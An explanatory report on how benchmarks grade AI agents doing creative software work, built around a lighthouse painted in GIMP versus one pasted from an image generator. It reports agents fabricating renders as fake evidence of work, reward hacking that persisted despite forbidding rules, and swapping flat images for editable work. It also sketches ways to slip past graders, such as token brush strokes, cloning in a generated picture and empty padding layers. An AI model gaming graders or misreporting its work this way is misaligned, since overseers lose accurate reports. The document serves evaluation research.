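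Agents have also replaced editable work with flat images. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must follow a video tutorial to build an animated slide with Morph, a transition that moves objects smoothly from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 identified the right techniques but lost points because it inserted pre-rendered frames instead of the objects the benchmark's script required. Claude Opus 4.7 also produced pictures that only approximated the effect. A user who wanted to change the slide would notice the difference, even though an audience might not.

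Fabricated images are common in WeaveBench. Li and colleagues analysed 2,209 runs by three models, of which 1,735 failed, and attributed 17.6% of the failures to a "synthesized render". That is about 305 runs, or one in seven of all runs. Typically, the agent got stuck and made an image as evidence of work it had not done, although the rules forbade this and allowed it to skip the item. The scoring may still have given agents a reason to fabricate, because Li and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises a missing item more than an implausible one.

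GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when a judge saw only the delivered files and 33.3% when the judge also read the record of its work. Some of that difference comes from stricter grading of the process, so it doesn't measure how many results were faked.

A fake render is also worse than a pasted lighthouse image, because it is meant to convince the grader that a render took place. The lighthouse is still a usable picture if the agent is honest about where it came from.

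### How often do agents take a shortcut they could ignore?

Published examples don't show how often agents take shortcuts when an honest route is available. BaitBench measures this directly, but in machine learning rather than creative software. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents tables of numbers and asked them to write a program that predicts one column from the others. The agents could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked. The researchers had planted a shortcut that improves this score but doesn't help on a hidden test set.

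In one of the three kinds of task, every row belongs to an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is:

y = β·x + b_e + noise

Here x is the row's features, β contains the weights that a legitimate method can learn, and b_e is a fixed amount specific to the entity that can't be worked out from the features. Suppose a device's features imply a value of 10 and its fixed amount is 5, so its real values are around 15. An agent can average the device's earlier values and predict 15 without learning anything about the features. This works on the public test set, which contains the same devices, but not on the hidden set, which contains new devices with no earlier values to average.

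Two model judges classified the submitted programs and agreed on 93.6% of them (kappa 0.872). On average, they found reward hacking in 57.1% of the runs. The rate was 82.5% for the task with entities, 72.5% for one with near-duplicate rows, and 16.3% for one in which the answers were coin flips and the honest result was to find no pattern.

In half of the runs, the instructions also warned the agent against such shortcuts, including overlapping entities. This changed little:

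| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for more than half of the overall 6.2-point drop. Without it, the average drop would be about 3 points. Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either, with a rate of 56.3% when asked and 55.6% when not.

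"Reward hacking" is a harsh name for what some agents did in the runs without the rule. The agents were told to get the lowest error and not to use the test answers for prediction, but they weren't told not to average an entity's earlier values. A company that will keep making predictions for the same devices might well want that method. The agents also couldn't have known that the hidden set would contain new devices.

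The objection is much weaker for the runs with the rule, because the warning forbade the shortcut and agents still took it more than half the time. Six of the seven agents also showed some awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking. But an agent can notice a shortcut without recognising that it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%.

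The 57.1% is not a good estimate for painting, because BaitBench's agents were trying to improve a number they could see, while an agent painting a lighthouse usually gets no score until it finishes. Newer models may also behave differently. The small effect of the rule is more relevant because it suggests a ban on imported pictures might not stop an agent from using one.

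## Which grading methods notice a pasted image, and which rules prevent it?

In BaitBench, agents often took a shortcut that their instructions forbade, so a ban on imported pictures probably needs either a grader who can spot violations or a harness that prevents them. The two agents given the brief "Paint a lighthouse at dusk in GIMP and export it as a PNG" are a good test case. The painting agent makes its picture in GIMP, and the pasting agent exports a picture made by an image generator.

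### The two lighthouses under each method

The table shows what each method would probably report, inferred from how the methods work rather than from an experiment. It assumes that both pictures are competent, both agents also save a project file, and the pasting agent leaves the generated picture unchanged.

| Method | Painted lighthouse | Pasted lighthouse | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that reads the PNG | Pass | Pass | Both files open and have plausible colours |
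| Script that reads the project file | Pass, if it has the required layers | Fail if the script requires several layers, otherwise pass | An imported picture normally arrives as one layer, but a painting can also have only one |
| Two people comparing the pictures blind | Probably loses | Probably wins | They see the quality but not the origin |
| Model with a checklist | Pass | Pass | Both pictures show a lighthouse at dusk |
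| Milestones about the canvas | Pass, over many steps | Pass, all in one step | The milestones describe what the canvas shows |
| Full reading of the trajectory | Pass | Reports the import, and fails the run if the rules forbid it | The record shows a finished picture being opened |

A single layer or a sudden change to the canvas is a reason to look closer, but only the full reading identifies the import directly.

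Benchmark designers could improve the script with little extra work by saving a copy of every image file that reaches the machine and comparing each one with the exported PNG. An exact comparison would miss a picture that the agent had cropped or recoloured slightly. A looser comparison would catch it, but might also flag a faithful painting of a photo the user supplied.

Judges who see only the finished work may even reward a pasted image. Zhou and colleagues reported a 13.0% win rate for GPT-6 Astra's scenes against GPT-image-1, which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(0.87 / 0.13) ≈ 330 Elo points. A developer could therefore gain hundreds of points on a leaderboard of finished pictures by giving an agent an image generator, without improving how the agent paints. The estimate is rough because the agent drew with code and a model judged the results. There seems to be no published comparison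 in which people judge mouse-made paintings against generated pictures.

The evidence for reading the trajectory is better, though it comes from other kinds of work. Li and colleagues graded four GPT models' WeaveBench runs with and without the trajectory. Pass rates were 10.3 to 20.2 points lower with it, partly because the judge that read the trajectory also graded the process more strictly.

That judge looks for nine kinds of cheating, including drawing a fake screenshot with an image library, presenting crops of one screenshot as different views, and reading the hidden answers. It gives a run zero only if it can quote evidence from the record and its confidence is at least 0.85. Li and colleagues added each kind to the list after seeing an agent do it in a trial run, which keeps the list realistic, but the judge can miss a new trick until someone notices it. Importing a generated picture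 into a painting is not on the list, so a painting benchmark would have to add it.

### Harnesses that rule out the paste

In AgentDrawBench's JS Paint version, the agent can use the program's pencil, brush, airbrush, fill and shape tools, but it cannot run code or paste or import an image. The agent therefore cannot paste in a lighthouse, however loosely the brief is worded, provided the harness also blocks indirect routes such as the keyboard shortcut for pasting.

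In the benchmark's Blender version, the agent writes Python scripts that define the shapes, materials, lights and camera, and it can't use outside models, images or material libraries. A GIMP benchmark could copy this rule by allowing scripts that draw and blocking files that contain pictures. An agent could then write a loop to draw the tower's railings, but it couldn't import a picture of the whole tower.

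Some briefs come with a picture to work from, which makes a complete ban on outside images impractical. In a set of demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra recreate reference images in the style of ink, charcoal, watercolour and oil. The agent could view the reference any number of times, but its drawing code could not sample the reference's colours, trace it, copy blocks of its pixels or run it through a filter. These rules sensibly allow the agent to study a picture but not to copy it. The benchmark also keeps the programs the agent ran, so a grader can check them for breaches.

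CutVerse also permits only low-level mouse and keyboard input, but this would not prevent a paste. Its actions include keyboard shortcuts such as Ctrl+C, and 24 of its 186 tasks are about importing and managing files. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, gives agents ready-made commands for copying an image to the clipboard and pasting it. Checking whether a harness prevents pasting therefore means looking for a rule about outside images, not just a rule about clicks and keys.

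These limits make the tests less realistic. Designers routinely import logos, photos and textures, and many 3D artists use ready-made materials. Digital painters also pick colours from a reference photo or trace its outlines, and AgentDrawBench's rule forbids both. A good score in JS Paint would show that an agent can draw with basic tools, but it would be weak evidence of skill with GIMP's layers and masks.

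A ban on code also prevents agents from using loops and functions, which the survey *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (2026) lists among the advantages of programs. An agent making a lighthouse with 40 identical railing posts might have to drag each post into place instead of writing one short loop.

How much scores fall when an agent is limited to the graphical interface depends on the tasks, and none of the figures below are for painting. In WeaveBench, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks with both the graphical interface and the command line, but only 1.8% with the graphical interface alone. This is an extreme case, because WeaveBench includes only tasks that need both, and the many screenshots were also more than the models could take in. Li and colleagues quote much smaller differences for two older benchmarks. Success rose from 70.7% with the graphical interface alone to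 75.1% with both routes on MCPWorld, and from 40.1% to 43.3% on OSWorld-MCP.

Hu and colleagues defend CutVerse's restriction partly by arguing that professional creative programs mostly lack interfaces for code. That argument is weaker now that Adobe lets outside agents connect to its apps.

### Asking for a file that the user can edit

A benchmark can instead require a project file in which the tower is a separate object, so that the user can move it. The flat generated picture then fails because it doesn't meet this requirement.

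*DrawAI* (Cao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents rebuild each of 80 flat images as an editable file. The images are scientific figures, slides, posters and diagrams, and half are AI-made. An agent could cheat by placing the original image in the file as one large picture, which looks perfect but leaves nothing to edit. It could also produce many tiny fragments that are technically editable but meaningless. The benchmark therefore scores fidelity (how closely the result matches the original) and editability separately, using 39 criteria.

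The two scores can differ a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's text scored 95.7 for fidelity but only 67.0 for editability, meaning the words looked right but a user often couldn't edit them as text.

People who do this work also value editability. Five experts opened 200 of the rebuilt files as PowerPoint slides and rated each one's quality and usefulness for further editing. Their average ratings correlated at 0.93 with the editability score and 0.88 with the fidelity score. This strongly supports the measure for slides and diagrams, but nobody tested it on paintings.

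Averaging fidelity and editability into the overall score is a weakness, because a full-page copy that earned 100 for fidelity and 0 for editability would still get 50. Five of the 14 combinations of model and harness scored less than that without special help. Taking the lower of the two scores would give the copy 0. WeaveBench similarly caps a run's score at the score for its deliverables, so good marks for other qualities can't make up for bad results.

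A bigger problem in the lighthouse example is that software can cut a generated picture into layers afterwards. In Cao and colleagues' own workflow, one model finds the objects in the image and another reads the text. An agent then decides which parts to redraw as shapes and which to keep as cropped pieces of the picture. A second agent writes code that assembles the file, compares the result with the original and corrects it, for up to five rounds. Compared with agents given only the image and an instruction, the workflow raised average editability from 56.4 to 74.0 and fidelity from 75.7 to 78.7.

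*LayerD* (2025) splits flat graphic designs into layers that a user can move, resize and recolour. Its examples include images generated by FLUX.1, but it does not measure how well it splits them, because a generated image has no true layers to compare the results with. *ReDesign* (2026) describes an agent system that rebuilds layered design files from flat images.

The pasting agent could use such a tool to deliver layers called "sky", "tower" and "lamp". If the layers work properly, a user who wanted to move the tower can do so, and failing the agent for its layers would be unfair. A requirement for layers therefore tests whether the file is useful, but it can't show whether the agent painted anything.

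Graders still need to check that the layers have meaningful content, because an agent could add empty ones to reach a required number. *UniWorld-Design* (2026) counts a layer as blank if its mean opacity is below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule can misclassify layers with small objects. On a 1920 by 1080 canvas, a fully opaque object has to cover 20,736 pixels to reach 0.01, so a layer containing only a 100 by 100 pixel lamp would count as blank. A model judge also rates, from 0 to 5, qualities such as whether each layer contains one complete element and whether the background behind it looks plausible.

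The most direct check is to make an edit. *ReDesign* comes with a benchmark of 14,796 editing instructions covering layout, colour and text. For the lighthouse, a grader could move the tower 200 pixels to the left and see whether the move leaves a hole in the sky.

A record of how the agent made the file would help determine where its images came from. The system in *Editable Visual Design* (2026) delivers a layered page and a replay of the agent's decisions, including the prompts for its image assets. A similar replay for the lighthouse would show the user that the tower came from an image generator. For grading, the harness should produce this record, because an agent writing its own could leave out the prompt.

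### Requiring tools and strokes

Rules about tools seem to address the image's origin more directly. DrawingBench, for example, can require a certain tool and a minimum number of strokes. But the pasting agent could import its lighthouse and then add 20 brush strokes on a hidden layer, or in the colour already there. Zhu and colleagues specify that the judge for CanvasAgent limits the process score when one shortcut call replaces several required tools. An agent might avoid that limit by making the required calls as well as the shortcut.

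A stricter rule would require strokes to produce a minimum share of the final picture, such as 80%. The pasting agent would fail, because twenty visible strokes, each 200 pixels long and 10 pixels wide, cover at most 40,000 pixels, or about 2% of a 1920 by 1080 canvas. The agent could then change every pixel by slightly brightening the whole picture, so the grader would have to count only the pixels that come from painting tools. An agent could still get around this rule with GIMP's clone tool, a brush that copies pixels from another image, by using it to brush in the generated lighthouse stroke by stroke.

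A better test would replay only the agent's permitted actions on a blank canvas, leaving out imports and cloning. The painting agent's lighthouse should reappear, while the pasting agent's file would contain only the 20 pointless strokes. This would be difficult on an ordinary desktop. Cui and colleagues warn that replaying a recorded run is error-prone because the computer doesn't always respond the same way. It would be easier in a harness with a simple program and a complete log of the strokes.

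There seem to be no published tests of whether these rules stop a painting agent from pasting. The rules would probably catch careless attempts. An agent under pressure to score well might learn to add whatever strokes a rule counts, which would waste time and could make the picture worse.

### Writing the brief to match its purpose

Many of these difficulties come from a brief that doesn't specify what the test is for. A clearer brief can settle before the run starts whether an imported picture counts:

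| Purpose | Brief | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| To test skill with GIMP | "Start from a blank canvas and paint a lighthouse at dusk with GIMP's own tools. Do not import, paste, clone or generate images, and do not run scripts." | The record of the run |
| To get a usable picture | "Get me a picture of a lighthouse at dusk that I may publish. Use any method, and tell me where the picture came from." | The picture, the right to use it, and the agent's account of its origin |
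| To get a picture that the user can edit | "Make a picture of a lighthouse at dusk in GIMP, with the tower on its own layer and a complete sky behind it." | The project file, by moving the tower |

The pasting agent would fail under the first brief and could pass under the second if it is honest about the source. Under the third, it would have to separate the tower and fill in the sky.

WeaveBench's instructions are a good model for the first kind of brief. They list the forbidden methods and the approved ways to take a screenshot. They also allow an agent to draw an image with code when the image is the product, such as a bar chart or a small graphic for a game.

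Clear instructions make the verdict fairer but do little to prevent cheating, as the fabricated renders in WeaveBench and the forbidden shortcuts in BaitBench suggest. Li and colleagues argue that cheating on WeaveBench would be more common without its instructions. This is plausible, but every run included the instructions, so their effect was not measured.

Li and colleagues also recommend giving agents credit for openly admitting that they could not do something. Some simple arithmetic shows how large that credit has to be. Suppose an agent can't paint well enough to pass. If it hides a paste, it scores 1 when the grader misses it and 0 when the grader catches it. With q as the chance of being caught, the average score for hiding the paste is 1 − q. If an honest admission earns a score of a, then honesty pays when:

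a > 1 − q

If a grader catches 80% of hidden pastes, an agent does better by admitting a paste as long as the admission receives more than 0.2. If the grader catches only 30%, the admission must receive more than 0.7. Giving that much credit for a lighthouse the agent didn't paint would make the score nearly useless as a measure of skill. Credit for honesty therefore works best when the grader also reads the record carefully, especially in training, where the score shapes what the agent does next.

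### Penalising legitimate tools

A grader trying to catch pasted images can easily penalize good work. CutVerse includes the generative tools ComfyUI, Keling and Jimeng, and eight of its tasks are about generating material. Hu and colleagues want agents to generate material and then refine it in editing software, as many creators now do. All five agents passed every task in that category, but a rule that treated any use of a generator as cheating would have failed them for following the instructions.

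Scripts can also reject a run because the agent used an unexpected method. In one OSWorld-Verified task, the user wanted to change Chrome's language to Korean. The agent did this with shell commands instead of the browser's menus, and the checking script failed the run. Cui and colleagues count this as a false negative because the task allows more than one solution.

They also had two annotators review the runs that the scripts had failed. One found 37 false negatives and the other found 35, with 34 in common. The figures appear to refer to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed about 159 of the 361 tasks. If so, about 21% of its recorded failures were false negatives, and its success rate should have been about 65% instead of 55.9%. Only some of these errors involve an unusual method. In one that doesn't, the agent correctly identified a photo of Mount Hua but named the file "Mount Huashan.jpg",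 which was not on the script's list of accepted names.

The same review covered every run that the scripts had passed and found no false positives, so on these tasks the scripts were too strict rather than too lenient. This finding doesn't apply to the lighthouse, because most of these tasks, unlike the lighthouse, have a definite result to check.

When few agents cheat, a judge that seems accurate can still flag more honest runs than dishonest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 2,000 painting runs contain a forbidden paste. A judge who reads the records catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 honest runs (5%). More than half of the 185 flagged runs would then be honest. WeaveBench's requirement for quoted evidence should reduce such mistakes. The confidence threshold of 0.85 is less reassuring, because a model that reports 85% confidence isn't necessarily right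 85% of the time.

Stock images and generative fill (a tool that generates part of a picture to match the rest) are harder to judge because an agent may use them for only a small part of the work. An agent that paints the lighthouse and uses generative fill to remove a stray mark from the sky has still done most of the painting, unlike one that uses the tool to create the tower. A skill test could allow generated material for corrections and forbid it for the main subject, but this rule has to be in the brief before the run. If it isn't, it is fairest to judge the picture as usual and mark the skill that the tool replaced as "untested".

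When the rules do forbid a tool, a person should confirm the breach before the run gets a zero. In the example above, that would mean checking 185 runs instead of 2,000, and the reviewer could start from the step the judge quoted.

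## How can the methods be combined, and how certain is the resulting score?

Human review of suspected pastes doesn't grade the other runs, so a benchmark needs another method for those. Scripts, people and model judges are good at different parts of grading, so a creative benchmark can divide the work among them.

### A grading plan

For the lighthouse brief, the plan could look like this:

1. A script checks the requirements that the brief states, such as a PNG that opens and, if the user asked for one, a layer with the tower on it.
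2. People or models compare pictures for the same brief in pairs, without knowing which agent made them. They also say whether they would accept each picture, which a ranking can't show.
3. A judge reads the trajectory and reports how the agent made the picture, quoting the step where any outside image came in.
4. People review the runs on which graders contradict one another, plus a random sample of the rest.

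None of the benchmarks described so far uses all four steps.

Two methods contradict each other if, for example, the script finds no PNG but the trajectory judge concluded that the export succeeded. One of them must be wrong, and the script may have searched the wrong folder. If one method rates a picture as beautiful and another finds that the agent pasted it, both can be right, because quality and origin are different questions.

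The random sample matters because graders can make the same mistake. If the script and the model judge both accept a picture whose bottom half is missing, reviewing only the cases where they disagree will miss the error.

### What an average would hide

Suppose a benchmark gives each run a score from 0 to 100 for the stated requirements, the quality of the picture and whether the agent followed the rules on how to make it. These are invented scores for two agents:

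| Agent | Requirements | Quality | Followed the rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes a generated lighthouse | 100 | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| Paints a dull lighthouse and exports it in the wrong format | 50 | 40 | 100 | 63 |

The averages are equal, but the agents need different fixes. A user who only wants a picture would choose the first agent, and a researcher testing skill with GIMP would choose the second. If quality counted for half of the score and the others for a quarter each, the pasting agent would lead by 70 to 58. Its rank would depend on a weighting that someone chose more or less arbitrarily.

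*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) also does not average its checks. For every recorded score, it tests whether the benchmark's own grader reproduces the score, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent described the outcome truthfully, and whether the result holds across five runs. On 108 professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks.

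Some of the other 65 passes may have been deserved. A pass also fails if a check is inconclusive, for example because the grader can't be rerun offline. Requiring a run to pass every check also compounds the graders' false rejections. If four checks each wrongly reject 10% of good runs, independently, only 0.9^4 ≈ 66% of good runs pass all four. A creative benchmark should therefore publish the result of each check as well as the share of runs that pass them all.

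The check for traceable work would be the most useful one for the lighthouse. It traces each value in an answer to a command's output, the agent's inputs or text the agent typed. A painting benchmark could similarly trace each part of the picture to brush strokes, supplied files or outside images. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up value looks computed if the agent passes it through a script. An agent could exploit the same weakness in a painting by generating a lighthouse and brushing it in with the clone tool.

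### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

If developers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its pass rate. The judge passes most of the good runs and some of the bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

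Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

On one set of web runs, the Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 8% and a false-negative rate of 31%. If a judge with these rates passes 40% of an agent's runs, the agent's estimated success rate is (0.40 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.31 − 0.08) = 0.32 / 0.61 ≈ 52%. As a check, if 52 of 100 runs succeeded, the judge would pass about 36 of the successes and 4 of the failures, or 40 in all.

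The raw score is too low here because the agent's true rate is above 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.31) ≈ 21%, the point at which the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. For a weaker agent, with a true rate below 21%, the raw score would be too high.

The judge therefore also makes agents look more alike than they are:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

WebVoyager's original judge had a false-positive rate of 60% and a false-negative rate of 12% on the same runs, so it would shrink every gap between agents' success rates to 28% of its true size. Two agents that really succeed 60% and 40% of the time would score about 77% and 71%, reducing the gap from 20 points to 5.6.

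The correction applies only to the average. It can't tell a developer which of the 40 passes were wrong.

### A confidence interval for 100 tasks

A score from 100 tasks is uncertain even if every verdict is right. The usual 95% interval for a rate r from n tasks is:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

If people grade 100 runs and accept 52, the interval runs from 42% to 62%.

If a model judge passes 40 of the 100 runs, the same formula gives an interval of 30% to 50%. Correcting for the judge's mistakes raises the estimate to 52%, but dividing by 0.61 also widens the interval to 37% to 68%.

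Even this is too narrow, because it treats the judge's error rates as exact. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes their uncertainty. With p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of failed and successful runs in the human-labelled sample, the standard error is:

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FNR − FPR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The Universal Verifier's rates come from 106 runs, of which human graders passed only about 17. With m₀ = 89 failed runs and m₁ = 17 passed runs, the interval is 27% to 77%, which is nearly useless. Having the judge grade thousands more runs would narrow it only to about ±19 points, because the false-negative rate would still depend on 17 runs.

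For a benchmark of 100 tasks with one run each, having people grade every run therefore gives a more precise score than correcting a judge's scores. The judge becomes worthwhile when there are many more runs than people can grade. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling about ten successes and ten failures first, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty, which in this example would clearly be the successes.

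### Error rates from other tasks

The example also assumes that a judge makes mistakes as often on paintings as on web tasks. There is little reason to believe this, since a canvas has far less for the judge to read than a web page.

A large set of automated judgments can depend on a small sample of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that judged whether items from different peer reviews were similar. The researchers used 164 human-labelled pairs to correct its judgments on 65,704 pairs, and they note that this assumes constant error rates.

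A judge's error rates can differ between two models even when both answer the same questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J = 1 − FNR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged one model's answers and 0.09 when it judged another's. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

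Pasted pictures like the lighthouse could cause an especially bad error of this kind. Suppose an agent in a test of GIMP skill paints 30 good pictures and pastes the other 70. The judge sees only the pictures and passes 69% of the good paintings and 80% of the pastes, so the observed rate is 77%. If the developers then assume a false-positive rate of 8%, as measured on agents that paint honestly, the "corrected" rate is an impossible 113%, and they would at least know that something is wrong. If the judge passed only 40% of the pastes, the corrected rate would be a plausible 67%, more than twice the true rate of 30%.

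### A small sample of human verdicts

The safer approach is to have people grade a random sample of the same agent's runs on the same benchmark. Prediction-powered inference combines this sample with the judge's verdicts on many other runs:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the other runs + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the sample)

Suppose people grade 100 runs and accept 50. The judge passes 38 of those runs and 40% of another 1,000 that people have not graded. The estimated human acceptance rate is 40% + (50% − 38%) = 52%.

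If the judge's mistakes on the sample were 16 false negatives and 4 false positives, the 95% interval would be about 9.0 points either side. The human verdicts alone would give 9.8, so the judge's 1,000 extra verdicts narrow the interval by only about 0.8 points on each side. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to reduce the uncertainty. In this example the best factor is about 0.58, and the interval shrinks to 7.9 points either side. People would have to grade about 150 runs to reach that precision without the judge.

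Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) showed that PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass-or-fail verdicts. PPI++ is also more stable when the judge is weak, but it needs a separate human-labelled sample for each agent.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier results. Runs that people review because graders disagreed break this assumption, since they contain far more mistakes than usual. A benchmark should use the random sample to estimate the pass rate and the reviewed disagreements to correct individual verdicts.

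The method also can only correct the score to match human judgment. If the people who label the sample see only the exported PNGs, they will accept the pasted lighthouse too, and the corrected score will be precise but wrong as a measure of skill with GIMP. To judge that skill, they also need to see the trajectories.

### Success once or every time

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at it on the next attempt. Wang and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.6 repeatedly on a subset of DeskCraft's standard tasks. A single attempt succeeded 28.7% of the time, and at least one of six attempts succeeded on 45.6% of the tasks. On interactive tasks, the figures were 27.0% and 38.8%. The share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded fell as the number of attempts rose.

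The agent failed more than half of the standard tasks on all six attempts. If every task had the same 28.7% chance of success, it would be expected to fail only about 13% of them all six times. On the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded in about 63% of attempts. If 28.7% is its average success rate over all six attempts, it solved at most about 25% of the tasks every time.

Other agents are unreliable too. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, report that a GPT-5-based agent solved about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, two models had the same best score, 0.80, but one of them could not repeat it reliably.

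With n recorded runs of a task, of which c succeeded, this formula estimates the chance that k runs would all succeed:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so six runs give C(6, 2) = 15 possible pairs. If an agent paints an acceptable lighthouse in four of the six runs, the chance that both runs in a pair succeed is 6/15, or 40%, and the chance that at least one does is 14/15, or 93%. The 93% figure matters to a user who can look at two pictures and pick one, while the 40% figure is more relevant if nobody checks the work before it goes out.

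Some of the variation comes from the instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scripts would check, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An open brief will produce different pictures each time, so a benchmark should measure whether each picture is acceptable rather than how similar the pictures are.

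Five runs on each of 100 tasks provide much less information than one run on each of 500 tasks, because a hard task is hard in every run. To calculate a confidence interval, researchers should therefore resample whole tasks, with all of their runs, instead of individual runs.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more informative than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose agent A succeeds on 52 of 100 briefs and agent B on 40. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a gap of 12 points with a margin of about 14, so the difference could be luck. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use to compare settings, counts only the tasks on which the results differ:

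χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If A alone succeeds on b = 20 tasks and B alone succeeds on c = 8, then χ² = 144 / 28 ≈ 5.1. This exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

### What the grading costs

OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 person-hours for 305 tasks, and its annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each one. They labelled every step of each run, which takes far longer than accepting or rejecting a picture. At the Remote Labor Index's average of 11.4 minutes per verdict, three people could each grade 100 lighthouse pictures in a combined 57 hours.

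Zhilin Wang and colleagues also estimated the cost of judging recorded runs of all 305 tasks once, using 18 combinations of model judge and reasoning setting. At list prices, without discounts for repeated input, the totals range from $9.53 to $249.60, so the most expensive judge costs about 82 cents per task. A small judge at its highest reasoning setting cost $15.45. It agreed with people in 91.2% of cases about whether an agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 94.1% for the most expensive judge.

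These totals exclude the cost of the human labels used to measure the judges' reliability. They also exclude the cost of running the agents, which was between $0.15 and $9.56 per task. Running every task five times with the most expensive agent and judge would cost about $15,800, of which only about $1,250 would be for judging.

### Limiting false alarms

Stopping runs that look hopeless would save some of that money, but it could also end a run that was about to succeed. For example, a painting that starts with a layer of dark brown may look hopeless for a long time. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits how often such false alarms happen.

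An existing judge scores the run after every step. From earlier runs with known results, the method learns how these scores usually develop in successful and failed runs. It then calculates a ratio after each step t:

M_t = (probability of the scores so far in a failed run) / (probability of the scores so far in a successful run)

In practice, a simple statistical model estimates the chance of success from the scores so far, and the method converts that estimate into the ratio. If the estimated chance is 20% and half of the earlier runs succeeded, then M_t = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.5 / 0.5) = 4. The method raises an alarm when M_t passes a threshold.

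To set the threshold, Sadhuka and colleagues take a separate group of successful runs and record the highest ratio each one reached. They use the highest ratio because a run with 200 steps has 200 chances to cause a false alarm. They place the threshold high enough that few successful runs would cross it. Limiting false alarms to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 successful runs (0.9^29 is just under 0.05), and with fewer runs the method never raises an alarm.

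On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their method flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. A simple cutoff on the judge's scores caught 84% of the failures but also flagged 60% of the successes. On a set of maths problems, stopping flagged runs cut token use to 84% of the original but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, so false alarms can do harm even when their rate is controlled.

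The guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A new agent, a different kind of brief or a changed judge would require new labelled runs, and Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred were enough in their tests. Those tests all used maths and question answering, which have known correct answers. For paintings, people would first have to agree on which runs succeeded.

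The limit on false alarms also applies to successful runs as a whole, not to each style of work. If one in ten successful lighthouse paintings starts with a dark brown canvas, the method could stop all of those runs and still keep its false-alarm rate at 10%.

A benchmark could adapt the method to detect pasted images by calibrating it on runs where the agent painted the image itself, instead of on successful runs. This would limit the share of those runs that the method wrongly flags, though nobody seems to have tested it.
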